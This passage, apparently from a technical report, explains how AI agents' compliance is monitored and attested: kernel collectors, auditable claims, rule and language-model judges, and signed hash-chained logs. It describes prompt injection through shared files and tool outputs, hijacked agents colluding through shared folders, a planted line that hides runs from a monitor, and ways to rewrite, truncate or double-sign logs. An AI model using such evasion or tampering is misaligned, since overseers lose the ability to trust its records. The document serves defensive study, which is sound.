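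For the contract, the firm could keep records from both a hook and the kernel. The hook records the recipient and the attachment, and the kernel record can reveal a connection that has no corresponding tool call. Toyoda and colleagues also find that hooks and kernel monitors complement each other. By contrast, they find that adding a gateway to a harness's own checks gives more detail about some calls but leaves five paths that only a kernel monitor could cover.

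### How AEGIS collects and uses evidence

Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by writing AEGIS's rules about system events in the first place. On the clusters that AEGIS monitors, many users share storage and a scheduler called Slurm assigns their jobs to machines. Each agent's constraint profile has five dimensions:

- data access: which paths the agent may open, which are read-only, and how much data it may handle
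- network: which addresses it may contact and how much it may send
- tools: which tools it may run
- execution: its limits on time and memory, and the machines it may use
- data flow: which project boundaries it must respect and whether it may share data with other agents

A profile for the document agent could permit access to the contract's folder and the mail gateway, with a daily limit on outgoing data, but it could not express P-7, because approval is not a system event.

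A collector on each machine uses eBPF to watch six system calls. It logs file access from openat, counts bytes from read and write, tracks network use from connect and sendto, and detects new programs from execve. It doesn't watch the calls that delete or rename files. It records each call before the kernel carries it out or refuses it, whereas Agent-Warden checks the result of file operations and records only those that succeed. Records of attempts are useful for detecting a hijacked agent, but a claim about what an agent did needs evidence that the action succeeded.

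Every second, by default, the collector bundles the access log, the byte counts and a hash of the process's state, signs the bundle and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier also issues random challenges so that a collector cannot delay its reports. It compares the bundle with the profile and returns one of five verdicts: compliant, or a minor, moderate, severe or critical violation. AEGIS slows the job down for a minor violation, withdraws access to shared storage for a moderate one and suspends the job for a severe one. For a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

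The verifier also compares agents' activity. If one agent writes to a path and another reads from it within a set time, the verifier raises an alert for a possible hidden channel. Without this check, a hijacked agent could leave data in a shared folder for a second agent to send out, and each agent's conduct could look acceptable by itself. Legitimate teams of agents also exchange files this way, so the profile has to state which sharing is allowed.

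### What the AEGIS tests support

Li and colleagues tested four classes of attack. Three hid instructions where an agent would read them: in a shared data file, in a temporary folder that another user's job could write to, and in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, hijacked agents worked together to move data out. On a single 256-core machine, AEGIS detected every class in three of three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The delay and the verifier's use of the processor both depended on the time between bundles:

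| Time between bundles | Median detection delay | Verifier's CPU load |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 50 milliseconds | 0.44% |
| 1 second | 500 milliseconds | 0.04% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.004% |

The delay is always half the interval because Li and colleagues started each attack halfway through one. An attack that began just after a bundle closed would go undetected for nearly the whole interval. AEGIS does not block the first forbidden action, so the delay determines how much data can escape. The median loss in these tests was between 50 and 519 bytes, but the attacks sent very little data. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry about 60 megabytes in half a second.

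The other security results come from a controlled environment that ran the same classes of attack outside the deployed system. The full system again detected all four. Removing any one of four specialised checks (data volume, sensitive files, links between agents, or known injection text) let one attack through, cutting detection to 75 per cent. A policy with only path rules detected none. The check for known injection text is off by default, and without it AEGIS missed the compromised tool in this environment. That check examines tool outputs and messages between agents, but the signed bundles, as Li and colleagues describe them, contain neither.

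AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 benign actions across six workflows, which is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If each action independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, a test of 42 actions would show none about two times in three. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 benign actions a day would cause about ten false alarms.

The tests show that the collector and verifier work together on real hardware and that suitable rules can catch these four attacks. They provide little evidence of how many other attacks AEGIS would catch, because the researchers chose both the attacks and the rules, and three repetitions of one scripted attack mainly show that the timing is stable. No test included an attacker who studied a profile and then tried to steal data within its limits.

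The 0.04 per cent figure is the processor load of the verifier, which only checks bundles. The collector affects the agent's programs more directly. In the worst case, a program that only opened files took 24 per cent longer, and reading files took 28 per cent longer. Real programs do other work between these calls, so their slowdown should be smaller. In a controlled study of mixed work, the overhead rose from 1.1 per cent with 10 agents to 4 per cent with 500, similar to the range Zheng's and Cui's teams measured for their own recorders.

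All of these results assume that nobody has tampered with the kernel, the collector or the scheduler. A malicious kernel could withhold events from the collector, which would then sign an incomplete bundle. Anyone who controlled the scheduler could interfere with the job numbers that tie profiles to agents, or with the commands that stop a job. These assumptions are reasonable for a computing centre that wants to protect its own data from hijacked agents, because it runs all three components. But if the document firm ran AEGIS, its client would have to trust the firm's kernel, collector and scheduler in order to check the firm's conduct.

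## Judging the evidence against the policy

To check the firm's conduct in March, the auditor has three records: the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Whether they settle anything depends first on the wording of the claim. No set of records could settle "our agent is safe", for example. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

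- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that turns the records into a verdict

Zhao adapts this from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, under which practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before they accept a job. The order matters because if the firm could choose the rule after seeing the logs, it could decide that a click in the agent's chat window counts as an approval.

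The statement "A person approves every external email" specifies none of the four. Zhao's auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met P-7, version 3. The agent, the authorization server and the gateway each write one of the three records.

### Three verdicts

Zhao's decision rule gives such a claim one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one authenticated action in scope violated the policy. It is supported if every action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. This differs from the "inconclusive" verdict that a monitor returns during a run, which later events may resolve. March is over, so only another record of that month could help resolve an undecidable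 claim about it.

Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. If the claim is that every email the agent sent had approval, and the logs show 400 emails, one proven violation contradicts it, whatever the other 399 entries contain. But 400 approved emails do not support the claim if the agent could have sent another that no record captured. The auditor would receive the same records whether or not that extra email had approval, so no sound rule could return "supported". To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that would have revealed the extra email, such as the mail gateway's log.

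When a violation consists of something missing, the auditor can conclude that the evidence contradicts the policy only if the relevant records are complete. For example, to establish that nobody granted permission for an email, the auditor needs a complete log of permissions granted during the period when someone could have approved it.

### The March emails

Zhao constructed the records of the March case for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the rule but does not test it. It follows the claim through five states of the evidence.

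In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. This shows nothing about what the agent sent, so the claim is undecidable.

State B adds the three logs for email tx-19, which the agent sent on 4 March. The agent's log lists grant g-5531. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a signed-in user, Alvarez, approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15 and computed a matching hash. These records, from three separate writers, show that this email met P-7. The claim about March still needs a match for every other delivery.

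In State C, the auditor looks at tx-23, which went to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface under Alvarez's account, but no grant. The gateway confirms the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant, and it holds none for this email. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the whole March claim. Alvarez may well have wanted to send it, but the records show only that the interface logged a confirmation. According to a draft internet standard that Zhao cites, confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

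State D concerns tx-31. The agent's log records no grant and lacks the identifier that would link its entry to the other logs, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. The verdict on this email is therefore undecidable. Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be an error, because a grant may have existed even though the surviving records don't contain one. The lost log is a separate failure of record-keeping. If the lost hour had come before the agent sent tx-23, the missing log could have contained the grant for that email too, and tx-23 would no longer contradict the claim.

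In State E, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no matching grant, but P-7 covers only the agent's emails, so the verdict on the fourth email is undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

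The firm can learn from each undecidable verdict what to record in future. In the worksheet for the case, Zhao recommends logging the linking identifier on every send and having the gateway record which program sent each email. Zhao also suggests that the gateway check the grant before delivery, which would have stopped tx-23.

### Deterministic monitors

An auditor can match four emails by hand, but thousands need a program. A deterministic monitor, which always returns the same verdict for the same trace and policy, repeats four steps:

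1. Read the next event and translate it into the policy's terms, such as approve, revoke or send.
2. Update the stored state. For P-7, this is the set of live grants.
3. Evaluate each rule against the event and the state.
4. Emit a verdict that names the event, the rule and the policy version, then return to step 1.

On the March logs, the monitor finds a live grant for tx-19 and reports no violation, but finds none for tx-23 and reports one.

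The same steps can also block actions before they happen. *AgentSpec* (2025) adds a response to each rule, such as asking the user to confirm a large payment. The system in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tries each tool call on a copy of its simulated world and commits the effect only if the rules permit it. It also gives all the facts from one tool call the same position in the trace. Otherwise, an email with two attachments and two recipients would count as four steps, and a rule about "the last ten steps" would cover fewer calls than intended.

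Most of the difficulty lies in step 1. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for rules about the order and timing of events. In one run, the agent searched a database, read an entry, asked for confirmation and deleted the entry. The translation dropped the search and the read, which no rule mentions, and left an approval followed by a destructive action. MonPoly reported no violation. In another run, the agent sent data out with no approval in the log, and MonPoly reported a violation.

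The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action, and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data agents read. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on agents running GPT-4o (70.1 per cent), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent). In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved even though MonPoly applied the rules correctly. An earlier version of the translation also treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, and matched them in the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

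More specific rules check where a payee or recipient came from. An attacker could defeat a simple version of such a rule by planting one line of text, which hid 94 to 99 per cent of the runs the rule would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying each name to the lookup that produced it. P-7 is less exposed to both problems because its approvals come from the authorization server and its recipients from the gateway.

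### Judgement by a language model

A deterministic monitor can compare two hashes but cannot determine whether a summary discloses identifying information. For rules that depend on meaning, *Agentic process evidence* proposes evaluators that read the session logs. One option is to use a language model as a judge. The operator gives it the policy and the trace and asks for a verdict, which software extracts from the reply. The design puts the result in a separate signed object that names the policies, logs, evaluator and evaluator version, so a reader can distinguish a model's verdict from the original record.

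*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao et al., 2026) tested how well models detect guideline violations in 318 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a healthcare provider and an insurer. The researchers altered some of the agent's instructions, so they knew which replies broke the original guidelines. GPT-5 caught 78 to 84 per cent of the violating replies, depending on the domain, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 91 to 95 per cent. However, no model gave the correct guideline and verdict at every turn in more than 57 per cent of conversations. GPT-5 tended to fault compliant replies by adding requirements the guidelines didn't state, and to accept violating replies that came close to what the guidelines required. The researchers had favoured violations that another model judge missed, so ordinary violations may be easier to catch.

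Two other studies used records of agents' actions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions for a judge to check whether each action pursues a goal that the user did not set. This is narrower than checking compliance with an operator's whole policy. The study used recorded AgentDojo runs and synthetic runs from another benchmark, AgentDrift. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) generated runs of coding agents from 127 patterns of real security incidents.

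| Judge | Test data | Violating runs caught | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |
| Language-model judge in StepShield | Coding agents | 95.4% | 5.6% |

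With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same instructions, the false-alarm rate was eight times higher on AgentDrift than on AgentDojo. AgentDrift includes harmless runs designed to look suspicious, which may explain part of the gap. A firm therefore cannot assume that a benchmark's false-alarm rate applies to its own agent.

According to *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026), a system called AgentAuditor did better, reaching human-level accuracy on ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 labelled agent records. But human labels can depend on how strictly people read a policy, and *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports that about a tenth of ASSEBench's safety cases are ambiguous in this way.

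Weng and colleagues tested whether rewording a policy without changing its meaning changes a judge's verdict. Three people certified that each rewording kept the meaning. The researchers also ran the original prompt three times to measure how often the verdict changed without any rewording. In the worst case, moving the exceptions to the start of the policy changed 9.1 per cent of verdicts beyond that baseline. Depending on the judge, 18 to 43 per cent of all changes came from harmless rewordings of clear cases. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge they tested, showed no extra changes from rewording, although its repeated verdicts disagreed 6.3 per cent of the time. When the researchers made the policy more lenient, all the judges' verdicts shifted in the right direction, so the judges were responding to its content. For attestation, the policy's hash has to cover the exact text that the judge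 received, since an equivalent text might produce a different verdict.

A judge that reads a trace perfectly can still lack the facts it needs to assess compliance. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built test cases in which compliance depended on facts missing from the agent's context. For example, an email to a client's contact may look acceptable in the trace even though that person left the company last week. The missing facts also affect the labels that researchers use to score judges. When Wu and Gong reviewed 600 traces by hand, they changed 5.3 per cent of the original labels.

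Letting the judge look up facts helps only if it bases its verdict on what it finds. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database and confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows correctly. It still marked the run as a failure because it had received a false preliminary assessment, which it treated as expert opinion.

### Shared failings

If the judge and the agent are similar models, they may make the same mistakes. An agent might include a job title in a summary because it wrongly treats job titles as unable to identify anyone, and a judge that makes the same error would approve the summary. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions with known answers, judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same error. They therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from their own provider or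 family. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) concludes that agreement between a judge and a related model does not automatically count as independent verification.

Using a judge from another model family may help. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen model answered prompts containing a misleading appeal to authority, and having a second model from the Qwen family check its answers raised accuracy from 66.5 to 74 per cent. GPT-4o was a better checker on three of the four biases tested, but the best checker depended on the bias. Favouritism also varies between families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Some apparent favouritism may reflect real differences in quality, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons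 can mix these differences with bias.

Using several judges may also help. Weng and colleagues found that when the policy's wording changed, different judges changed their verdicts on largely different cases, so a second judge might catch some of these errors. It would help less with mistakes that most models make.

Prompt injection links the two models more directly, because text that hijacks the agent could also mislead a judge that reads the same trace. AlignmentCheck reduces this risk by reading the agent's actions but not the tool outputs in which an attacker hides instructions. As a result, it cannot check rules about what the agent read.

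None of these measures shows how often a firm's own judge and agent fail together. For that, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring each pair of models against known answers. The firm could get those answers by planting violations in test runs and having people label a sample of real runs. It would need to repeat this after updating the agent, because *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that an unchanged judge's error varies from one version of an agent to the next.

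### When violations are rare

Suppose that one action in 10,000 violates the policy, and that a judge catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant actions. These rates are better than any in the table above. Out of a million actions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Compliant actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
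| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 per cent. In general, if π is the share of actions that violate the policy, t the share of violations that the judge catches and f the share of compliant actions that it flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, false alarms from the many compliant actions outnumber real alarms. Catching the last 1 per cent of violations would hardly change that ratio. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

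When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Axelsson described this effect for intrusion detection in 2000, and Abbasi and colleagues calculated it for AI agents. If 2 per cent of runs were hijacked, 32 per cent of AlignmentCheck's alarms would be real with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo, but only 5.4 per cent on AgentDrift. A larger share of alarms is real when violations are more common. But even at a violation rate of 8 per cent, no model in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests models as predictive monitors, caught at least 75 per cent of violations while keeping at least 70 per cent of its alarms real.

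An alarm from such a judge is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is not enough on its own to contradict a claim. At two minutes each, checking the 10,098 alarms would take a person about 337 hours and confirm 99 violations.

The absence of an alarm is much more reliable for a single action, since only one unflagged action in nearly a million is a violation, mostly because violations were rare to begin with. But a statement that all the unflagged actions complied is false if the judge misses even one violation. If its misses are independent of one another, the judge has only a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of catching all 100 violations, so the firm could not safely sign such a statement even after reviewing every alarm.

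A small deployment has a different problem. If the document agent writes 200 summaries a month and all comply, the judge will still flag two on average, and only 13 per cent of months will pass without an alarm. A firm that had promised its clients a clean result every month would be tempted to rerun the judge until it raised no alarms. The record should therefore include every run of the judge.

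For the promise about identifying information, the firm could sign a narrower claim than "no summary disclosed any". It could state that a named version of the judge, using a policy text with a given hash, examined all 200 summaries once and flagged three, and that a named reviewer found no violation in those three. An auditor can check each part against records. The claim should also give the judge's miss and false-alarm rates and describe the data the firm measured them on, so that clients can decide how much to trust the result. The verdict on P-7 should go in a separate claim because it doesn't require the judge, and the judge's errors should not cast doubt on it.

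## Signing the record and issuing a compliance claim

An auditor can repeat a check on the March emails only if the logs have not changed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of systems that trace agents' actions, found that the published descriptions of the systems it compared did not establish any protection against tampering. The usual protection comes from older audit logs. The firm links the entries so that an altered entry no longer matches the next one, and an outsider keeps a short value, computed from the whole log, that can be used to detect later changes.

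### Linking and signing the entries

Suppose the document agent reads a contract, emails it to press@example.net and then emails it to the client. For each event, the recorder takes four steps:

1. It writes the event in a fixed format, with a sequence number and a time. As with the policy file, a different spacing would give a different hash.
2. It adds the hash of the previous entry.
3. It hashes the result, which gives the entry its own hash.
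4. It signs the entry with its private key.

If eᵢ is the event in entry i, that entry's hash is:

dᵢ = H(eᵢ, dᵢ₋₁)

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier event. The hashes below are invented and shortened to three characters. A hash from SHA-256, a common choice, has 64 characters.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the contract (a41) | None | 7c2 |
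| 2 | Email a41 to press@example.net | 7c2 | 9e5 |
| 3 | Email a41 to the client | 9e5 | b08 |

The email to the press had no grant, so someone at the firm later changes the recipient in entry 2 to the client's address. This changes the entry's hash from 9e5 to 41d. The old signature doesn't match the new text, and entry 3 still contains the old hash. An intruder without the signing key can't repair the signature, but the firm has the key and can re-sign the altered entry and those after it. The last column assumes that an outsider kept b08, the log's original final hash.

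| Edit | Signature on entry 2 | Link from entry 3 to entry 2 | Final hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the recipient | Fails | Fails | Matches b08 |
| Also sign entry 2 again | Passes | Fails | Matches b08 |
| Also correct the link in entry 3 and sign it again | Passes | Passes | Fails (now c77) |

After the third edit, the log passes every check an auditor can run on the log alone. Only the outsider's copy of b08 exposes the change. A checkpoint is a final hash that another party holds, together with the number of entries, the time and the recorder's signature.

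Cutting off the end of a log is even easier than rewriting it. If the firm deletes entry 3, the signatures and links in entries 1 and 2 remain valid, because no entry contains anything about later ones. If it deletes both emails, the log shows only that the agent read a contract. A checkpoint from just after entry 1 would not reveal either deletion, but one that covers all three entries would, because the log would have fewer entries than the checkpoint covers.

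The firm can therefore rewrite or remove anything it recorded after the latest checkpoint held by an outsider. With hourly checkpoints, that is up to an hour of activity. The firm should send checkpoints on schedule even when the agent is idle, so that the outsider notices if one fails to arrive. It should also send a final one when the month ends. None of this shows that the recorder logged every action.

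### Merkle trees

A chain is awkward for a client who wants to check a single email. To connect entry 2 to the checkpoint, the client needs every later entry as well, and some of those concern other clients. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value remains, called the root. With three entries:

root = H( H(d₁, d₂), d₃ )

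The firm gives entry 2 and the two hashes d₁ and d₃ to the client. The client computes d₂, combines it with the others and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. If anyone has changed the email's recipient, the roots differ. For a log of a million entries, the client needs only about 20 hashes, because each level of the tree halves the number of values. A similar short proof lets the holder of an old checkpoint confirm that a newer root extends the same log.

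The hashes do not reveal the other emails if the firm adds a random value to each entry before hashing it. Without that value, someone could guess a likely recipient and attachment, hash the guess and look for a match. *From Agent Traces to Trust* suggests committing only to the structure of a trace (its events, links and order). This may be enough to detect deletion and reordering without disclosing tool-call arguments. But if the commitment left out the arguments altogether, the firm could change a recipient unnoticed, and P-7 depends on the recipient.

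*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a record for teams of AI agents and robots. The recorder closes a window of messages, signs its Merkle root and links it to the previous window. Several outside parties, including the machines' vendor, an insurer and a regulator, keep copies of that root. These parties would have opposing interests after an accident, so they are unlikely to agree on a rewritten history. Each message also cites the hashes of the messages it acts on, so deleting a cited message leaves a visible gap. The design assumes that nobody steals a signing key and that the agents influence one another only through the recorded channel.

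### What the claim contains

The March records contradicted the firm's claim, so suppose that it then set the mail gateway to refuse any email without a grant, and that every email in April complied. Its claim for April would contain:

| Field | April claim |
|---|---|
| Subject | Every email with an attachment that the document agent sent to an external address |
| Policy | Hash of P-7, version 3, with the list of the firm's own domains |
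| Period | 1 to 30 April 2026 |
| Log roots | The root and number of entries for each of the three logs |
| Verdict | Supported, with the name and version of the program that reached it |
| Signer | The firm, identified by its public key |
| Expiry | 31 July 2026 |

The roots tie the verdict to particular logs. Without them, the firm could answer an auditor's questions in June with a different set of records. The August expiry date limits how long a client should treat April as a guide to the agent's present conduct. It does not change whether the April emails complied. If the firm discovered in May that someone had stolen its signing key, it would have to revoke the claim before the expiry date.

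A common format for such claims is the in-toto statement. The in-toto framework began as a way to show which steps produced a piece of software. Its statements have three main parts: the subject, which is one or more items with their hashes; the predicate type, which is a web address that identifies the kind of claim; and the predicate, which is the claim itself. *TRACE v0.1*, a format for agent records, has a working example on its page in the Python package repository PyPI. The subject is a downloadable file with its SHA-256 hash, and the predicate type marks the statement as a record of publication. A user can use the statement to check that a particular automated workflow on GitHub published exactly that file.

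The statement has no signature of its own, so the signer puts it in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), which holds the statement, a label for its format and one or more signatures. Each signature covers the label and the statement's exact bytes. The verifier can therefore check a signature without first interpreting the statement or converting it to a standard form, and changing the label would invalidate the signature. The firm and its auditor could both sign the April claim in the same envelope.

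An in-toto subject needs a hash, but a month of emails isn't a single file. *Agentic process evidence* uses either the outcome of the agent's work, such as a change to a code repository, or the session log as the subject. For April, the firm could put the final checkpoints of the three logs in one file, use that file as the subject and place the other fields in the predicate. *Agentic process evidence* also cites each session log by its hash. If the firm later deletes a log to protect personal data, the signed statement remains, but nobody can recheck the verdict against that log.

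### What transparency logs add

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, point out that a signer can later disown a valid signature by claiming the key was stolen, or can dispute the time of signing. The firm could also sign one April claim for the client and a less favourable one for a regulator, and both signatures would verify.

A transparency log makes this harder. It is an append-only Merkle tree run by someone other than the signer. The firm submits its claim, or just the claim's hash if the details are confidential. The operator adds it to the tree and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the claim is in the log. The client can then confirm that the claim existed by a certain date, and the firm cannot quietly replace it. A regulator who searches the log under the firm's name can find both versions of the April claim.

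This works only if the operator shows everyone the same tree. An operator who colluded with the firm could show the client one tree and the regulator another, so outside witnesses need to compare the log's checkpoints. The operator can also add a claim without checking whether it is true, so a false claim can get a valid receipt.

*SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) applies the idea to individual actions. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF architecture for transparency logs. In the proposal, the agent's operator signs a record of each important action, and an independent custodian runs the log. The custodian's rules for accepting records cover the hash chain, the order of times and the completeness of the sequence. The custodian would therefore notice a missing sequence number when the next record arrived, rather than an auditor finding it months later.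 This version of the proposal dates from April 2026 and expired in October.

### Proof of Execution

The April claim draws on logs that separate systems kept for other purposes. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes a system that produces the evidence and the certificate together. It has four components. A planner, which contains the language model, proposes actions. A gateway allows or refuses each one, an effector carries out the allowed actions, and a recorder seals the events. A malicious document can mislead the planner, so the design does not rely on the planner being trustworthy.

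An execution consists of three objects, x = (C, T, R):

- The contract C states whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which version of the policy applies and when the permission starts and ends. Its hash identifies it.
- The event stream T is the signed, hash-linked log. Each event also points to the events that led to it, and each action with an effect points to the gateway's decision on it.
- The replay context R contains what someone needs to run the execution again, including the versions of the model and tools, the random seeds and the inputs the agent received.

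A validator first confirms that the three objects are well formed. For example, no event may be its own ancestor. It then makes five checks:

1. The execution starts with one signed approval under a contract that is in date and not revoked, and this approval precedes every action with an effect.
2. Each such action also has its own earlier "allow" decision from the gateway, which covers that kind of action under the same contract.
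3. Nothing that follows from a refused request has an effect.
4. Every event has a valid signature and the correct hash of the event before it, and the sequence numbers only increase.
5. The inputs and settings declared for each event match the replay context.

Rhodes and Kang give the example of an agent that is allowed to look up share prices but tries to place an order. The gateway refuses, and if a later event in that branch changes the trading records, the third check fails. For each of the first four checks, they also construct a system that fails only that check and breaks the matching guarantee, so none of the four is redundant.

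The second check tests whether the gateway's decision covers the capability that the agent used. If the firm defined that capability as "send email", one decision could cover any recipient. To enforce P-7, the definition would have to include the recipient and the attachment's hash.

The system issues a certificate only if all five checks pass, and the operator's policy may also require a successful replay first. The certificate contains the contract's identifier, the root of the event stream, the hash of the replay context and the time. The system can later revoke a certificate so that others stop relying on it, but this does not alter the finding about the past execution. The gateway signs the certificate with its own key. A client would therefore be relying on a component run by the firm to certify decisions that the same component made.

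During a replay, the tools return the stored results instead of contacting live services. Rhodes and Kang prove that the replay ends in the same state as the original if the software always behaves the same way on the same inputs and R contains every input. Language models often fail the first condition. Du and Chen note that processing several requests at once can change a model's arithmetic enough to prevent an exact replay. Repeated replays on a hosted model can provide only statistical support.

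#### When the event stream is complete

The five checks apply to recorded events, so an unrecorded email would pass unnoticed. Rhodes and Kang prove a lemma that rules out unrecorded changes under four conditions:

- The effector's credentials are necessary for any lasting change within a declared boundary.
- No other component's credentials can make such a change.
- The effector must send each event to the recorder and receive a sealed acknowledgement before it makes the change.
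- Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

Every change has an earlier record because it must go through the effector, the effector needs an acknowledgement before it acts, and nobody can forge an acknowledgement. The lemma covers lasting changes, such as edits to a file. The same reasoning extends to emails if only the effector can send them, but not to reading a confidential file, which changes nothing.

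It also works in only one direction. If the effector crashed after the acknowledgement but before the change, the stream would contain an event for a change that never happened, much like the unanswered decisions in Shaw's crash tests.

In practice, the firm must ensure that only the effector holds the password to the agent's mail account. If an administrator has copied that password into a script, the first two conditions fail, and the agent could use the script to send email without a record.

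#### The soundness bound

Rhodes and Kang also limit how often an attacker can get an execution past the validator when it actually broke one of the system's guarantees, for example because the agent acted without permission. The probability is at most:

negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term covers forged signatures and pairs of different records with the same hash. Here λ stands for the strength of the cryptography, and "negligible" means that the term shrinks extremely fast as λ grows. The other three are the probabilities of failures in the deployment:

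- ε_tc (trace completeness): an action took effect without a record, perhaps through a leaked password.
- ε_dep (dependencies): an event depended on an input that nobody declared or captured.
- ε_clock: the recorder's clock ran backwards, so an expired permission could look current.

Longer keys reduce the first term but not the other three. For example, a longer signing key does not make an administrator less likely to leave a password in a script. If ε_tc is one in a thousand, the bound cannot be lower than that. The operator can reduce these three terms only through how it handles credentials, records inputs and controls clocks. Rhodes and Kang do not estimate them for any real deployment. The argument also assumes that the gateway and recorder are honest, so the bound does not apply if the firm running them corrupts either one.

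#### Speed and tampering tests

The prototype ran on one machine, and each figure below is the average of 1,000 trials.

| Workload | Without the system | With the system | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five-step task | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| Batch of 50 parallel actions | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The system added about 2.7 milliseconds both to a single action and to the whole batch, so the percentage overhead depends mostly on how long the work took without it. The gateway's decision took 1.1 milliseconds under a fairly simple policy and would take longer under a complex one. A typical stream of eight events compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes, but storing the inputs could make that 10 to 100 times larger for an agent that reads long documents.

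Rhodes and Kang then injected two kinds of tampering, with 10,000 trials of each. In one, the effector made changes without a gateway decision, and in the other, they replaced, reordered or deleted events. The validator rejected every altered stream and accepted every unaltered one. The design guarantees this result, since every alteration broke a link or left an action without a decision, and the validator checks for both. The trials confirm that the code works as intended but, as Rhodes and Kang acknowledge, they don't show how the system would perform against someone who had stolen a signing key.

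### Two draft formats

Proof of Execution is one company's design. For records that pass between organisations, two drafts propose common formats.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* defines a record of a whole session: the messages, the tool calls and their results, the model's reasoning where available, and system events such as permission changes. The record must identify the model and its provider. One signature covers all of it, and the signer can attach receipts from a transparency log. The format has no hash links between entries, so a verifier can tell that a signed record was altered but not which entry changed. The draft allows signing only at the end of the conversation or at defined checkpoints, and until it signs, the firm could edit the record undetected.

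The session's start and end times also appear in a summary outside the signed part, where anyone could change them without invalidating the signature. A verifier should take the times from the signed record.

The draft does not treat a valid signature as proof that a record's contents are true, although the proposal's slides for the IETF's 125th meeting promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

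TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) uses a more compact record. A sample in *TRACE v0.1* describes a payments agent that made three tool calls. It contains the model's name and a hash of its weights, a processor-signed measurement of the software environment, the hash of the policy and whether the system enforced it, the sensitivity of the data, and a single hash for all the tool calls. A client with this record can identify the policy but cannot see any of the calls unless the operator supplies them separately. The record also includes a verifier's appraisal, but no field for a verdict on each action.

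| | Conversation records | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | Full content | One hash and the number of calls |
| Policy | No dedicated field | Hash, version and enforcement mode |
| Software environment | Optional description | Hardware measurement |
| Transparency log | Optional receipts | Link to a log entry |
| Status | Individual IETF draft, second version of August 2026 | Version 0.2, a draft open for comment |

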